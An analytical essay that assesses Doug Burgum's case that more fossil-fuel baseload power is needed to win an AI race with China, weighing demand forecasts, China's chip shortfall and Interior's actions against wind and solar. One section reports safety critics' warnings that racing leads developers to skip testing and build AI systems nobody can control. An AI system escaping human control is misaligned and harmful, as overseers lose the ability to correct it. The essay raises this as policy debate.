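# Criticisms of Doug Burgum's energy-dominance case for winning the AI race

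## Burgum's argument and how it ranks climate change and AI risk

Doug Burgum is the US Secretary of the Interior and oversees roughly 500 million acres of federal land and the oil, gas and coal beneath much of it. In 1983 he mortgaged inherited farmland to invest in Great Plains Software, an accounting-software company in Fargo, North Dakota. He later ran the company and sold it to Microsoft in 2001 for $1.1 billion. He was governor of North Dakota from 2016 to 2024 and joined President Donald Trump's cabinet in February 2025. He also chairs the National Energy Dominance Council, the White House body that coordinates the administration's "energy dominance" policy of expanding US energy output, chiefly oil, gas and coal, for economic and strategic advantage.

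In both jobs Burgum argues that the United States is in an "AI arms race" with China and will lose it unless the country builds more power plants that run around the clock, most of them burning fossil fuels. Energy analysts and Democratic senators dispute parts of this case. Other critics, including some employees of the leading AI companies, think racing to build more powerful AI is itself the danger.

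### Power terms

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts of power, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. In a May 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Burgum said that "one gigawatt is Denver."

Baseload plants are those that operators intend to run day and night. Rigzone's *USA Needs More Electricity to Win AI Race, Says Trump Energy Czar* gives coal and natural gas as examples; nuclear reactors also qualify. Operators can turn a dispatchable plant, such as a gas turbine, up or down on demand. A wind farm without storage is not dispatchable because it is intermittent, meaning it produces power only when the weather allows.

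A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power the whole time. A 100-megawatt wind farm running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 876,000 megawatt-hours. If it generates 306,600, its capacity factor is 35%. Wind and nuclear plants have different capacity factors, so a gigawatt of wind and a gigawatt of nuclear do not deliver the same amount of electricity.

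Baseload and dispatchable power are not the same. A gas plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons has a low capacity factor but is fully dispatchable, and batteries can store solar power for use in the evening. Burgum usually says that the grid lacks baseload, but if the shortage falls in the busiest hours of the year, the grid needs power that operators can call on in those hours, which need not come from a plant that runs all year.

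### The argument step by step

Burgum's case begins with the claim that "AI is manufacturing intelligence," which he made at his Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Burgum Nomination*, 2025). On this view, a data center is a factory that turns electricity into intelligence, and a country that produces less intelligence than its adversaries falls behind in "every job, every company, and every industry". "I think we should all stop calling them data centers," he said in a radio interview later that year (WDAY Radio, *U.S. Interior Secretary Burgum talks AI calling it an ‘opportunity’*). In May 2026, he told an oil conference in Bismarck that North Dakota could turn its gas into electricity, turn the electricity into intelligence and ship the result out by fiber-optic cable (Orledge, *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war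 ‘gift to the world’*, 2026).

Burgum says the factories need power now because the decisive period is short. He told the senators that the AI revolution would happen during Trump's term, "when we have generalized intelligence that we can manufacture". He also thinks the power industry is unprepared. He told the podcast host David Friedberg that the tech industry never used more than 1% of US electricity during his 30 years in it, because computers and software kept getting more efficient. Then in 2025 the five biggest tech companies came to CERAWeek, a large annual energy conference, with about $300 billion of capital spending between them. Burgum recalled that he never attended a meeting about capital spending in his seven years as a corporate officer at Microsoft, because there were none. He expects small modular reactors (nuclear units built to a standard design in a factory) to help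 only in the 2030s. Until 2030 he is counting on gas, which he called "the fastest thing we can get online".

Meanwhile, China is adding power plants, many of them coal-fired, faster than the United States. Burgum grants that the US leads in the technology but believes that "China is winning on electricity", as The Washington Times (2025) quoted him. The worry is that a country with better chips and models could still lose because it lacks the electricity to run them. He describes the stakes in military terms, telling Friedberg that without AI for targeting and defense, the US could not stop hypersonic missiles and might lose its fleet "in the first hour of a conflict". RealClearWorld headlined another interview that spring with a broader version of the same fear, *Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race ‘Controls the World’*.

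Burgum argued that the choice of power plants matters too, saying, "Without baseload, we are going to lose the AI arms race to China." In the podcast interview he said, "You can't run an electrical grid with just intermittent power," and pointed to the blackout in Spain in April 2025, which came shortly after the country had celebrated its first day of fully renewable supply. The timing suggests a link, but it does not by itself show that wind and solar caused the failure. At the hearing he said that 95% of the projects waiting for approval were intermittent. He blamed federal policy, saying that tax incentives favored wind and solar while regulation held back everything else.

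The argument is most defensible as a case for balance, and Burgum has at times put it that way. When Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada asked whether renewables plus battery storage amount to baseload, he answered, "Yes, that is certainly the future." But he said storage was still a few years from working at grid scale, and that the country would need two systems until then. In October 2025, in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Doug Burgum* (2025), he still listed renewables among the sources the US should expand. Orledge wrote that by the Bismarck speech, Burgum had moved away from the "all-of-the-above" policy he used to advocate. No restatement of the argument from September 2026 or later turned up.

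Even if a grid cannot run on wind and solar alone, it does not follow that the next gigawatt should come from gas or coal. The grid already has a great deal of both, and an extra wind farm can save fuel or free up capacity even if it could never power a city by itself. Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, made a similar point in spring 2025 without naming Burgum. In remarks quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*, he told the left that the AI race cannot be won without fossil fuels and the right that it cannot be won "with fossil fuels alone".

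### The "real existential threat"

Burgum has ranked the AI race above climate change at least three times, in increasingly firm terms. According to the Washington Examiner, he complained at a Washington conference in spring 2025 that energy policy rested on the idea that the biggest existential threat was "a degree of temperature change in 2100". He said the real threat was "perhaps" a nuclear weapon or losing the AI race. In the podcast interview in May, he dropped both the nuclear weapon and the "perhaps". *Burgum* (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025) reported his remarks to journalists on September 10, 2025, at Gastech, a natural gas conference in Italy. "The real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change," he said. The threat was that "we could lose the AI arms race if we don't have enough power." He added, about rising temperatures, "I'm worried about the next generation,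 but that's all solvable."

Burgum told Friedberg that climate change is solvable because innovation will deal with whatever problems it brings, and that innovation requires electricity. By that logic, burning more gas now helps produce the innovation that will later address climate change.

Burgum's comparison is lopsided in two ways. First, he compares a mild version of climate change with the worst version of losing the race. Schonhardt and Hiar note that burning fossil fuels has already warmed the planet by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius over the past 150 years, so "a degree" roughly describes the warming so far and leaves out what further emissions would add. Second, he assumes that innovation can undo the effects of warming but not a loss in the AI race. If human ingenuity can do the former, it could presumably also help a country that has fallen behind in AI to catch up. To rule that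 out, Burgum would need a further premise, such as that a lead in AI compounds until no rival can close the gap. Some people believe this, and he hinted at it in his remark about generalized intelligence, but he did not argue for it in Italy.

### The climate objection and his replies

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii had objected eight months earlier, at Burgum's confirmation hearing. Burgum had made a national security argument, testifying that energy dominance would end wars abroad. Hirono argued that burning more fossil fuel would not end wars and might well start new ones, and she cited two former defense secretaries. Chuck Hagel had called climate change a national security threat and a "threat multiplier" in 2014, and James Mattis, a Trump appointee, had told a Senate committee in 2017 that it was affecting stability in places where US troops operate. Burgum replied that he did not know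 of that specific testimony and that carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, could deal with the emissions.

As governor, Burgum set a goal of making North Dakota carbon neutral by 2030, largely by storing carbon dioxide underground. He told the senators that the country should consider cleaning up traditional fuels if it could do so for less than it spends on subsidizing renewables. Brown, McDermott and Dura (2025), in *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*, reported that skeptics say carbon capture is untested at scale and lets the fossil fuel industry carry on much as before. They also reported that when asked whether climate change is a problem, Burgum called it a "global phenomenon".

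His other reply is that American restraint achieves nothing. He told the committee that if the US produces less energy, demand stays the same and production moves to countries such as Russia and Iran, which take less care of the environment. He added that US carbon dioxide emissions had fallen over the previous 20 years while China's had doubled. The argument about shifting production has some force for exported oil and gas, but it is harder to apply to a new gas plant beside a new data center in Texas, because the demand is new and the emissions occur in the US. Burgum could answer that China would otherwise train the same models on coal power. However, this assumes that the total amount of AI development is fixed and only moves between countries, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which each side spurs the other on.

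If developers completed every gas plant now planned for data center sites in the US, emissions from the country's power sector would rise by about 10% from 2025 levels, according to a November 2026 report by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites the report. Developers often cancel projects, so the actual increase could be smaller, but the estimate also leaves out any gas plants that serve data centers through the wider grid.

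Burgum could accept the 10% figure and keep his ranking, since an increase of that size in one sector of one country would change the world's temperature very little. But the estimate does weaken his evidence. He cited falling US emissions as proof that America can expand energy production and protect the environment at once, and these plants would raise emissions from power generation.

Pollution may also hinder the buildout he wants. Liu and colleagues list it, along with noise, heat and water use, among the causes of local opposition to data centers. One monitoring group counted at least 106 data center projects, worth about $198 billion, that were blocked or delayed amid community opposition in the first half of 2026. Over the summer, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted some gas plants that directly power data centers from rules on pollutants that cause acid rain. The exemption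 removes a regulatory obstacle but also gives neighbors another reason to object.

Several energy experts, including Jesse Jenkins of Princeton University and Aaron Bartnick of Columbia University, responded directly to Burgum's remarks in Italy. In the comments that Schonhardt and Hiar quote, they mostly criticized his hostility to wind and solar rather than his ranking of climate change and AI risk. Bartnick argued that anyone who believes the AI race is existential should want more of every kind of power.

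### What the claim leaves out about AI

In AI research, "existential risk" usually refers to the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. Burgum uses the term for the danger of China having powerful AI. He told the senators that falling short on electricity "could be how we lose the cold war with them". Both he and the people who fear AI itself expect it to become very powerful soon, but they disagree about whether the main concern is who builds it or whether anyone can control it.

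Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department how the technology race presents an existential threat to people. Aubrie Spady, a spokesperson, replied without answering the question. She called the reporters' questions "sensational and ill-informed", said that winning the race was "critical to America now, and for generations to come", and suggested that anyone who could not see this should not be covering the subject.

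While governor, Burgum moderated a session on AI's risks and benefits with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The National Governors Association's *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities* describes the session. Burgum's quoted remarks are about productivity, jobs and competition between states, and he wondered aloud whether Americans would regulate themselves into slower growth. Andreessen discussed the risks, arguing that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, most of which are already illegal, and leave the technology alone. This approach suits fraud or bank robbery, where there is a person to prosecute, but it is less useful if the system itself does something no one intended.

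No statement by Burgum on loss of control, misuse of AI or safety testing turned up in his speeches and interviews. Most of these were about energy, and he may have addressed the subjects elsewhere, so this doesn't show that he has no view. When he talks about what AI will do for ordinary people, he talks about benefits. In Bismarck he said that it might "cure cancer" and described a Mayo Clinic tool that finds early signs of pancreatic cancer in scans.

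The opposing view received wide public attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance "not unreasonable". Constantin (2026) collected these statements in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

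Critics of racing argue that a developer that fears coming second has a reason to shorten its tests and to release or rely on systems it does not fully understand, and that its rivals will then do the same. Winning would not remove the threat, they argue, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it, and racing faster makes that outcome more likely. A policy that supplies electricity because of the race, and treats any delay as a defeat, adds to the pressure, although more electricity is not dangerous in itself and a data center can run safety tests as readily as it can train a new model.

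Trump gave the standard reply that same week. Asked whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, he said he was not. He worried instead that losing the race would leave the US "in a very bad position", and he estimated its lead over China at about a year. The reasoning is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the lead shrinks and may disappear, and the most powerful systems then belong to a government that Americans cannot hold to account. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critique of the administration, identifies the argument's key premise, that once officials define technological primacy as a matter of national security, they can reject any slowdown as a strategic risk.

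The reply is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a slowdown that China joins. The European Union was calling for global rules that same week, ahead of a meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The case for a joint slowdown depends largely on whether the American and Chinese governments could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. The size of the lead also matters, because a country that is a year ahead could spend part of that year on testing and still be in front. This is probably the best safety argument for Burgum's program, since more electricity would help protect that lead, but he did not make it in any of the remarks described here.

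We also found no safety critic who has answered Burgum by name. Coxon was writing about Anthropic and OpenAI, and the president made the administration's case that September. Others doubt that extinction is the right place to start. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast from the same month, Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright discussed whether existential fears are crowding out attention to more immediate threats from AI. Burgum's choice between a warmer planet and a Chinese victory does not cover those threats either.

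## How much power AI needs, and whether power decides the race

Burgum's argument depends on the claims that data centers will need far more electricity and that electricity will determine which country leads in AI. In May 2025 he described the AI race as "really driven by access to electricity". Good evidence supports the first claim, although forecasters disagree by tens of gigawatts. The second claim is much weaker, mainly because China has plenty of power but is short of chips.

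### Forecasts for 2030

In June 2026, the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimated that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. They now use roughly 4.5%, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026). The laboratory's previous forecast, from December 2024, was 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The new forecast is higher but extends two years further, so it does not necessarily mean that the laboratory now expects faster growth. EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, did raise its outlook. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range of 9% to 17% for 2030, based on demand 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

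Utilities expect even more. Each year they send federal regulators forecasts of electricity demand, which the consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, found that expected five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 38 GW, then 64 GW, then 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the latest figure. Total electricity use would grow by 5.7% a year, faster than in any decade since the 1960s.

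Growth so far is much slower. In September 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that US electricity consumption would rise by about 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, 2026). In October, it forecast increases of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027 (Enerdata, *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year*, 2026). By November, it expected growth in power generation to slow from 2.7% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026).

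The EIA and the utilities could both be right only if growth speeds up sharply after 2027. The utilities' forecasts imply that electricity use will be 32% higher in 2030 than in 2025. If the EIA's October figures hold, use would have to grow by about 8.3% a year from 2028 through 2030, close to the 8.5% average of the 1950s, when households were buying many new appliances. More likely, some of the expected data centers will open late. John Wilson, the lead author of the Grid Strategies report, has acknowledged that supply chain delays might push the 2030 targets into the early 2030s, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*.

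Slow growth in national power demand can hide a boom in data centers. The insurance broker Howden found that their power demand is growing by 19% a year while the grid grows by 2% (reported in Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). A sector that uses 4.5% of the country's electricity and grows by 19% adds less than 1% to national demand in the first year.

The strain is also concentrated in a few regions. In June 2026, the consulting firm ICF concluded that the main Texas grid and PJM have no spare capacity for growth beyond 2027 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). PJM covers the District of Columbia and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and has the largest cluster of data centers in the country. Bank of America analysts projected that data center demand would outpace utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden,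 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*).

### Why forecasts can run high

A developer that wants to build one data center may ask several utilities for power and then choose whichever can connect it first. Energy Central calls this "ghost booking". If a developer takes a 1 GW project to three utilities and each includes the project in its forecast, the national total rises by 3 GW. This can happen without any utility making an obvious mistake, because each sees only one plausible customer.

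Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. Regulators generally let them earn a return on what they invest in plants and power lines, so more expected demand can justify more investment and more profit. Good (2026) reported that utilities exposed to large new loads were forecasting higher earnings growth, and that several, including Duke Energy and Southern, had significantly increased their five-year capital plans. This shows an incentive but doesn't show that any of them inflated a forecast, since a utility that honestly expected new customers would also raise its spending.

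Some forecasts also assume that new customers will draw close to their peak power almost all the time. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the utilities' figures imply a load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) of 96% for new demand. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, reported 82% for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke plans for 80%. This error would mostly inflate the forecast for total energy use. The 90 GW figure measures peak demand, so its accuracy depends on how many data centers companies build.

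Overestimating power demand can cost customers money for decades. In the 1970s, a public power agency in Washington State set out to build five nuclear plants to meet demand that never arrived, and finished only one. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never ran, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

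PJM has started to vet projects more strictly. In January 2026, it cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW (Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*), and for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW. About half of the reduction for summer 2026 came from data centers and other large loads, and most of the rest from a weaker economic outlook, according to Utility Dive. But PJM also raised its long-term growth forecast from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which would bring peak demand to about 222 GW by 2036.

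### Why they can run low

Behr (2026) noted in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* that, as recently as 2021, PJM expected peak demand to grow by just 0.3% a year. Utilities across the country also underestimated growth. If even half of the 166 GW forecast in the 2025 filings arrives, the 24 GW forecast in the 2022 filings will look far too low.

In a May 2026 report, PJM (2026) tested a recent forecast directly by comparing the large loads it had forecast for July 2025 with what those customers actually used. The published figures add up to 7,735 megawatts forecast and 8,167 megawatts used, so the forecast was about 5% too low. In Dominion's territory, actual use was 12% above the forecast. However, PJM had made the forecast only months earlier, when most of the data centers already existed or were nearly finished. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about proposals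 for 2030, where duplicate applications matter most.

Burgum's main evidence was the tech companies' $300 billion of capital spending, so his case doesn't depend on the utilities' numbers. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he added that these companies "will do anything" for power and that utilities "have never seen a demand curve" like this. Spending is better evidence than connection requests in one respect, because a company can file several requests for one project but can't spend the same money twice. But the spending figure doesn't show how many gigawatts the money will buy, or in which country.

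### Checking the forecasts against chips

The supply of AI chips limits how much power AI data centers can use, because the power goes to running and cooling the chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, ten million chips would need 14 GW. Running all year, they would use about 123 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2.8% of the electricity that the EIA expects the US to generate in 2026.

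90 GW of new data centers would need about 64 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. The true number would be lower, because data centers also contain ordinary servers and newer chips tend to draw more power. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would be 45 million. The US would have to get all of these chips while other countries are trying to buy them too.

In mid-2024, the investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030. Partly for this reason, Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' 90 GW forecast is probably about 25 GW too high. Using the disputed 25 GW would take about 18 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

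The Berkeley laboratory's estimate is more recent and also starts from equipment shipments, but the laboratory states it as a share of national electricity use. To compare it with the others, we assumed that national use grows by 2% a year and that data centers run at an 80% load factor. EPRI projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from about 185 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 to between 380 and 790 billion in 2030 (EPRI). We converted this estimate in the same way.

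| Source | Method | New data center demand by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, added up by Wilson and colleagues | Load forecasts | About 90 GW |
| TD Cowen | Chip shipments | 65 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Equipment shipments | About 52 GW (36 to 76) |
| EPRI | Existing and planned sites | 28 to 86 GW |

The laboratory's central figure of 52 GW depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. It would be about 67 GW if national power use grew as quickly as the utilities expect. Either way, 90 GW looks too high. But even 50 GW would be an enormous increase, equal to 50 Denvers by Burgum's measure, so his first claim still holds.

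### China's 94.5 gigawatts of coal

To show how far ahead China is on electricity, Burgum told Friedberg that China "last year brought on 94 and a half gigawatts of coal powered electricity". He compared this to adding a California and a New York in one year.

Burgum's figure for new coal power comes from a report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor, two groups that track coal projects, but it counts plants on which construction began in 2024. That total was the highest since 2015 (Fortune, 2025). CREA's *When coal won't step aside* puts the coal capacity that came online in 2024 at 30.5 GW, down from 49.8 GW the year before, so Burgum's figure was about three times too high.

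He also left out most of the generating capacity China built. According to Construction Briefing, China commissioned 356 GW of wind and solar in the same year, almost 12 times the coal capacity it added. A gigawatt of solar produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of coal, but even if the wind and solar plants had a capacity factor of only 15% and the coal plants 60%, the wind and solar would still generate nearly three times as much electricity.

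Burgum could fairly reply that the plants China started building in 2024 will mostly be running within a few years, and that China evidently sees a need for coal alongside its renewables. According to the report, clean energy in China "is being layered on top of an entrenched reliance on fossil fuels". China's example supports building a lot of every kind of power plant, but it gives little support to a policy that favors coal and gas over wind and solar.

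His broader point about China's electricity is much better supported than the coal figure. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the US (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). The country plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable.

### What China lacks

China is a long way behind in computing power, though it should already be ahead if electricity decided the race. A Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

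Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building at Horinger. They calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which chips were inside from the buildings' opening dates and Huawei's chip sales. They arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

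Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the same efficiency, a Huawei site with as much computing power as Colossus 2 would need around 2.4 gigawatts. That is a lot for one site but very little for China, which added 30.5 gigawatts of coal power in a slow year.

China as a whole could also power many times more chips than Huawei has sold. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. At Horinger's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, together they would need about 2.3 GW, not counting cooling.

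US export controls cause much of China's chip shortage by restricting its access to the best American chips and to the equipment for making its own. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

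These comparisons are limited because Horinger and Colossus 2 are single sites, Huawei is not China's only source of chips, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the US. But the gaps are so wide that correcting for these limits would probably not close them.

### Whether power limits the United States

Burgum's best reply is that the two countries have different bottlenecks. China has power but lacks chips, while the US may lack the power to run the chips it has. On this view, Horinger shows only what is holding China back, and an American company gains nothing from chips it can't power.

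Several people who run AI companies agree with Burgum. According to Yew and Wen, OpenAI has warned that the US cannot keep its advantage if the "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk has called electricity the key constraint on AI growth. Both would benefit from faster permits and more power plants, so they aren't neutral, but they also know what is delaying their own projects. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years to build. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years.

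Some developers are already generating their own power instead of relying on the grid. Wilson and colleagues cite data that only 9% of planned data centers include their own generation, but these account for a third of planned capacity. Colossus 2 has permission to run 15 gas turbines on site. This suggests that the grid is too slow for the largest projects, but that a slow grid does not necessarily stop them.

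Companies can afford expensive workarounds because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running its computers all year would cost about $150 million, or just over 2% of the capital cost. Paying double for power would add little compared with the cost of leaving the chips idle. But paying more doesn't always get a company power sooner, because gas turbines have a backlog of several years.

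A power shortage may well slow the US down, and more power would help, but that doesn't mean the US would lose the AI race to China. Even if a shortage kept a fifth of America's new chips idle for a year, China would not have the chips to take advantage of the delay.

This could change if China gets more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the US exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would need only 4.2 gigawatts, which China could easily supply. For the next few years, US decisions about chip exports probably matter more to the race than how many power plants the US builds.

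Burgum's argument is stronger for later years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, even as its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows. If China eventually makes enough good chips, its electricity could become a decisive advantage in the 2030s. But Burgum told the Senate that the AI revolution would happen during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and China's electricity would help it less if the race were decided that early.

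## The cost of blocking wind and solar

Burgum says the country needs more power immediately, yet his department has spent much of the past two years delaying or cancelling wind and solar projects. Critics say this undermines his own goal. They argue that if the AI race depends on how quickly the United States adds electricity, the government should let companies build whatever they can finish soonest, which is now mostly solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

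### Who makes the objection

In his email to Schonhardt and Hiar about Burgum's remarks in Italy, the Princeton climate modeler Jesse Jenkins accepted that ranking energy dominance above climate concerns is at least arguable. But he said Burgum and the administration were "actively blocking" cost-competitive power sources that were ready to build, and called this "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape the future of AI.

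Eric Gimon, a policy adviser at the think tank Energy Innovation, said that anyone whose priority is "speed to power" should focus on clean sources because they are the quickest and cheapest to deploy. His argument did not rely on climate change. Recent construction supports it. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of new generating capacity in 2024, according to the EIA. Tax credits that are now expiring helped raise that share, so it could fall even if Interior took no action.

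Most of these critics have a stake in the matter. Energy Innovation works on climate policy. Aaron Bartnick, now a fellow at Columbia University, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Jesse Lee is a senior adviser at Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group. John Ketchum is chief executive of NextEra Energy, which builds wind and solar farms. He warned that the country could run short of power if "we take renewables off the table", though he spoke three months before Burgum and was not answering him. NextEra also owns gas and nuclear plants, so Ketchum has less reason to exaggerate than a pure wind developer would.

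"If you forfeit the energy race, you're forfeiting the AI race," Lee said. He and Jenkins both accept Burgum's premise that electric power decides the race, which is doubtful while China is so short of chips. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that Burgum's policy fails by his own standard, because that criticism doesn't depend on whether the standard is right.

### Interior's orders and lease deals

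On his first day in office, Trump ordered a freeze on new federal approvals for wind projects. In April 2025, the Interior Department told the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm near New York that already had its permits. The department lifted the stop-work order in May.

In July 2025 Interior tightened its rules for solar as well as wind. PV Tech's *US solar and wind face new barriers from tighter federal permitting rules* (2025) describes a list of 69 items, including leases, environmental assessments and construction plans, that now needed "elevated review", with Burgum making the final decision. PV Tech's *New US solar permitting challenges can be overcome* reports that each item had to pass through three offices in turn, ending with his. The list included consultations on endangered species, so the rules could also delay a solar farm on private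 land.

An August 2025 order required officials to weigh a project's expected energy output against the land it would use. Wind farms do badly on this measure because turbines must stand far apart, even though farmers can keep using most of the land between them.

The same month, Interior stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, when the project was 80% complete. In December 2025 it paused five offshore projects at once, citing national security.

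In 2026 the administration began paying developers to give up their offshore wind leases. TotalEnergies, a French oil and gas company, got nearly $1 billion for its leases. Invenergy agreed to take $765 million for four leases and to invest in American oil and gas, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. The utility Duke Energy accepted $129 million for a lease off North Carolina, according to Law360's *US Pays Duke Energy $129M To Drop NC Offshore Wind Lease*. Patteson (2026) calculated in *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects* that by early July the deals had ended plans for nine wind farms at a cost of $2.7 billion. McDermott (2026) reported in *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases* that another settlement, worth $1.2 billion, brought the total to nearly $4 billion in August.

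### What the courts have decided

Judges have mostly ruled against the administration. One let work on Revolution Wind resume in September 2025, and by early February 2026 judges had let work resume on all five projects paused in December.

The original freeze on wind approvals has also ended. In December 2025 Judge Patti Saris of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled it arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the government had not properly justified it. Officials had called the freeze temporary during a review, but after ten months they could give no end date. Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* that Interior appealed, then dropped the case in June 2026 without saying why.

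A separate case in the same court challenges the 2025 permitting rules. On April 21, 2026, a judge issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a policy while the lawsuit continues. According to ECT's *Regulatory Brief*, a consultancy's guide for developers, the injunction blocks both an energy density standard that the Army Corps of Engineers was using and the requirement that the Secretary's office sign off on the 69 items. It protects only members of the nine organizations that sued. We found no appeal ruling on the injunction.

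Winning in court has not always produced permits. *How to get a renewable energy project permitted under Trump* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that by June 2026 a limited group of solar projects was getting approvals after "a total blockade", but progress was still very slow. It advised developers to find a Republican champion or sue. In December, Interior was still delaying approvals, according to *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks on Wind and Solar* (Plumer and Halper, 2026). The Pentagon, which checks whether turbines would interfere with radar or flight paths, had nearly stopped clearing wind projects in April and largely continued the freeze despite a court order to lift it.

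States have sued over the lease deals, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the suits yet. Seven states led by New York challenged the TotalEnergies lease deal on June 2 (Offshore Engineer, *Seven US States Sue Fed. Government, TotalEnergies After Cancelling Offshore Wind Lease*, 2026). In September, Democratic-led states filed three more suits to undo payments on both coasts (Law360, *Blue States Expand Fight Over Trump Offshore Wind Buyouts*). New York leads two of those three, which together challenge about $1.4 billion in deals (Schuler, *New York Leads Lawsuits Challenging $1.4 Billion Offshore Wind Buyouts*, 2026).

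### How much power the country has lost

Climate Power counted nearly 14 GW of planned generation that was cancelled or delayed between January and August 2025. The count combines the two, so it doesn't show how much was cancelled.

Senator Martin Heinrich (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, gave much larger numbers in a July 2026 speech. He said the administration was "slow walking and stalling" 73 GW of solar, 30 GW of onshore wind, 16 GW of offshore wind and 43 GW of storage. Citing a report he had recently released for both claims, he also said that holding back renewables would raise utility costs across the economy by about $11.6 billion a year. He did not explain in the speech which projects the totals include or the report's assumptions about what would happen without the obstruction, so the figures are best read as an opponent's estimate.

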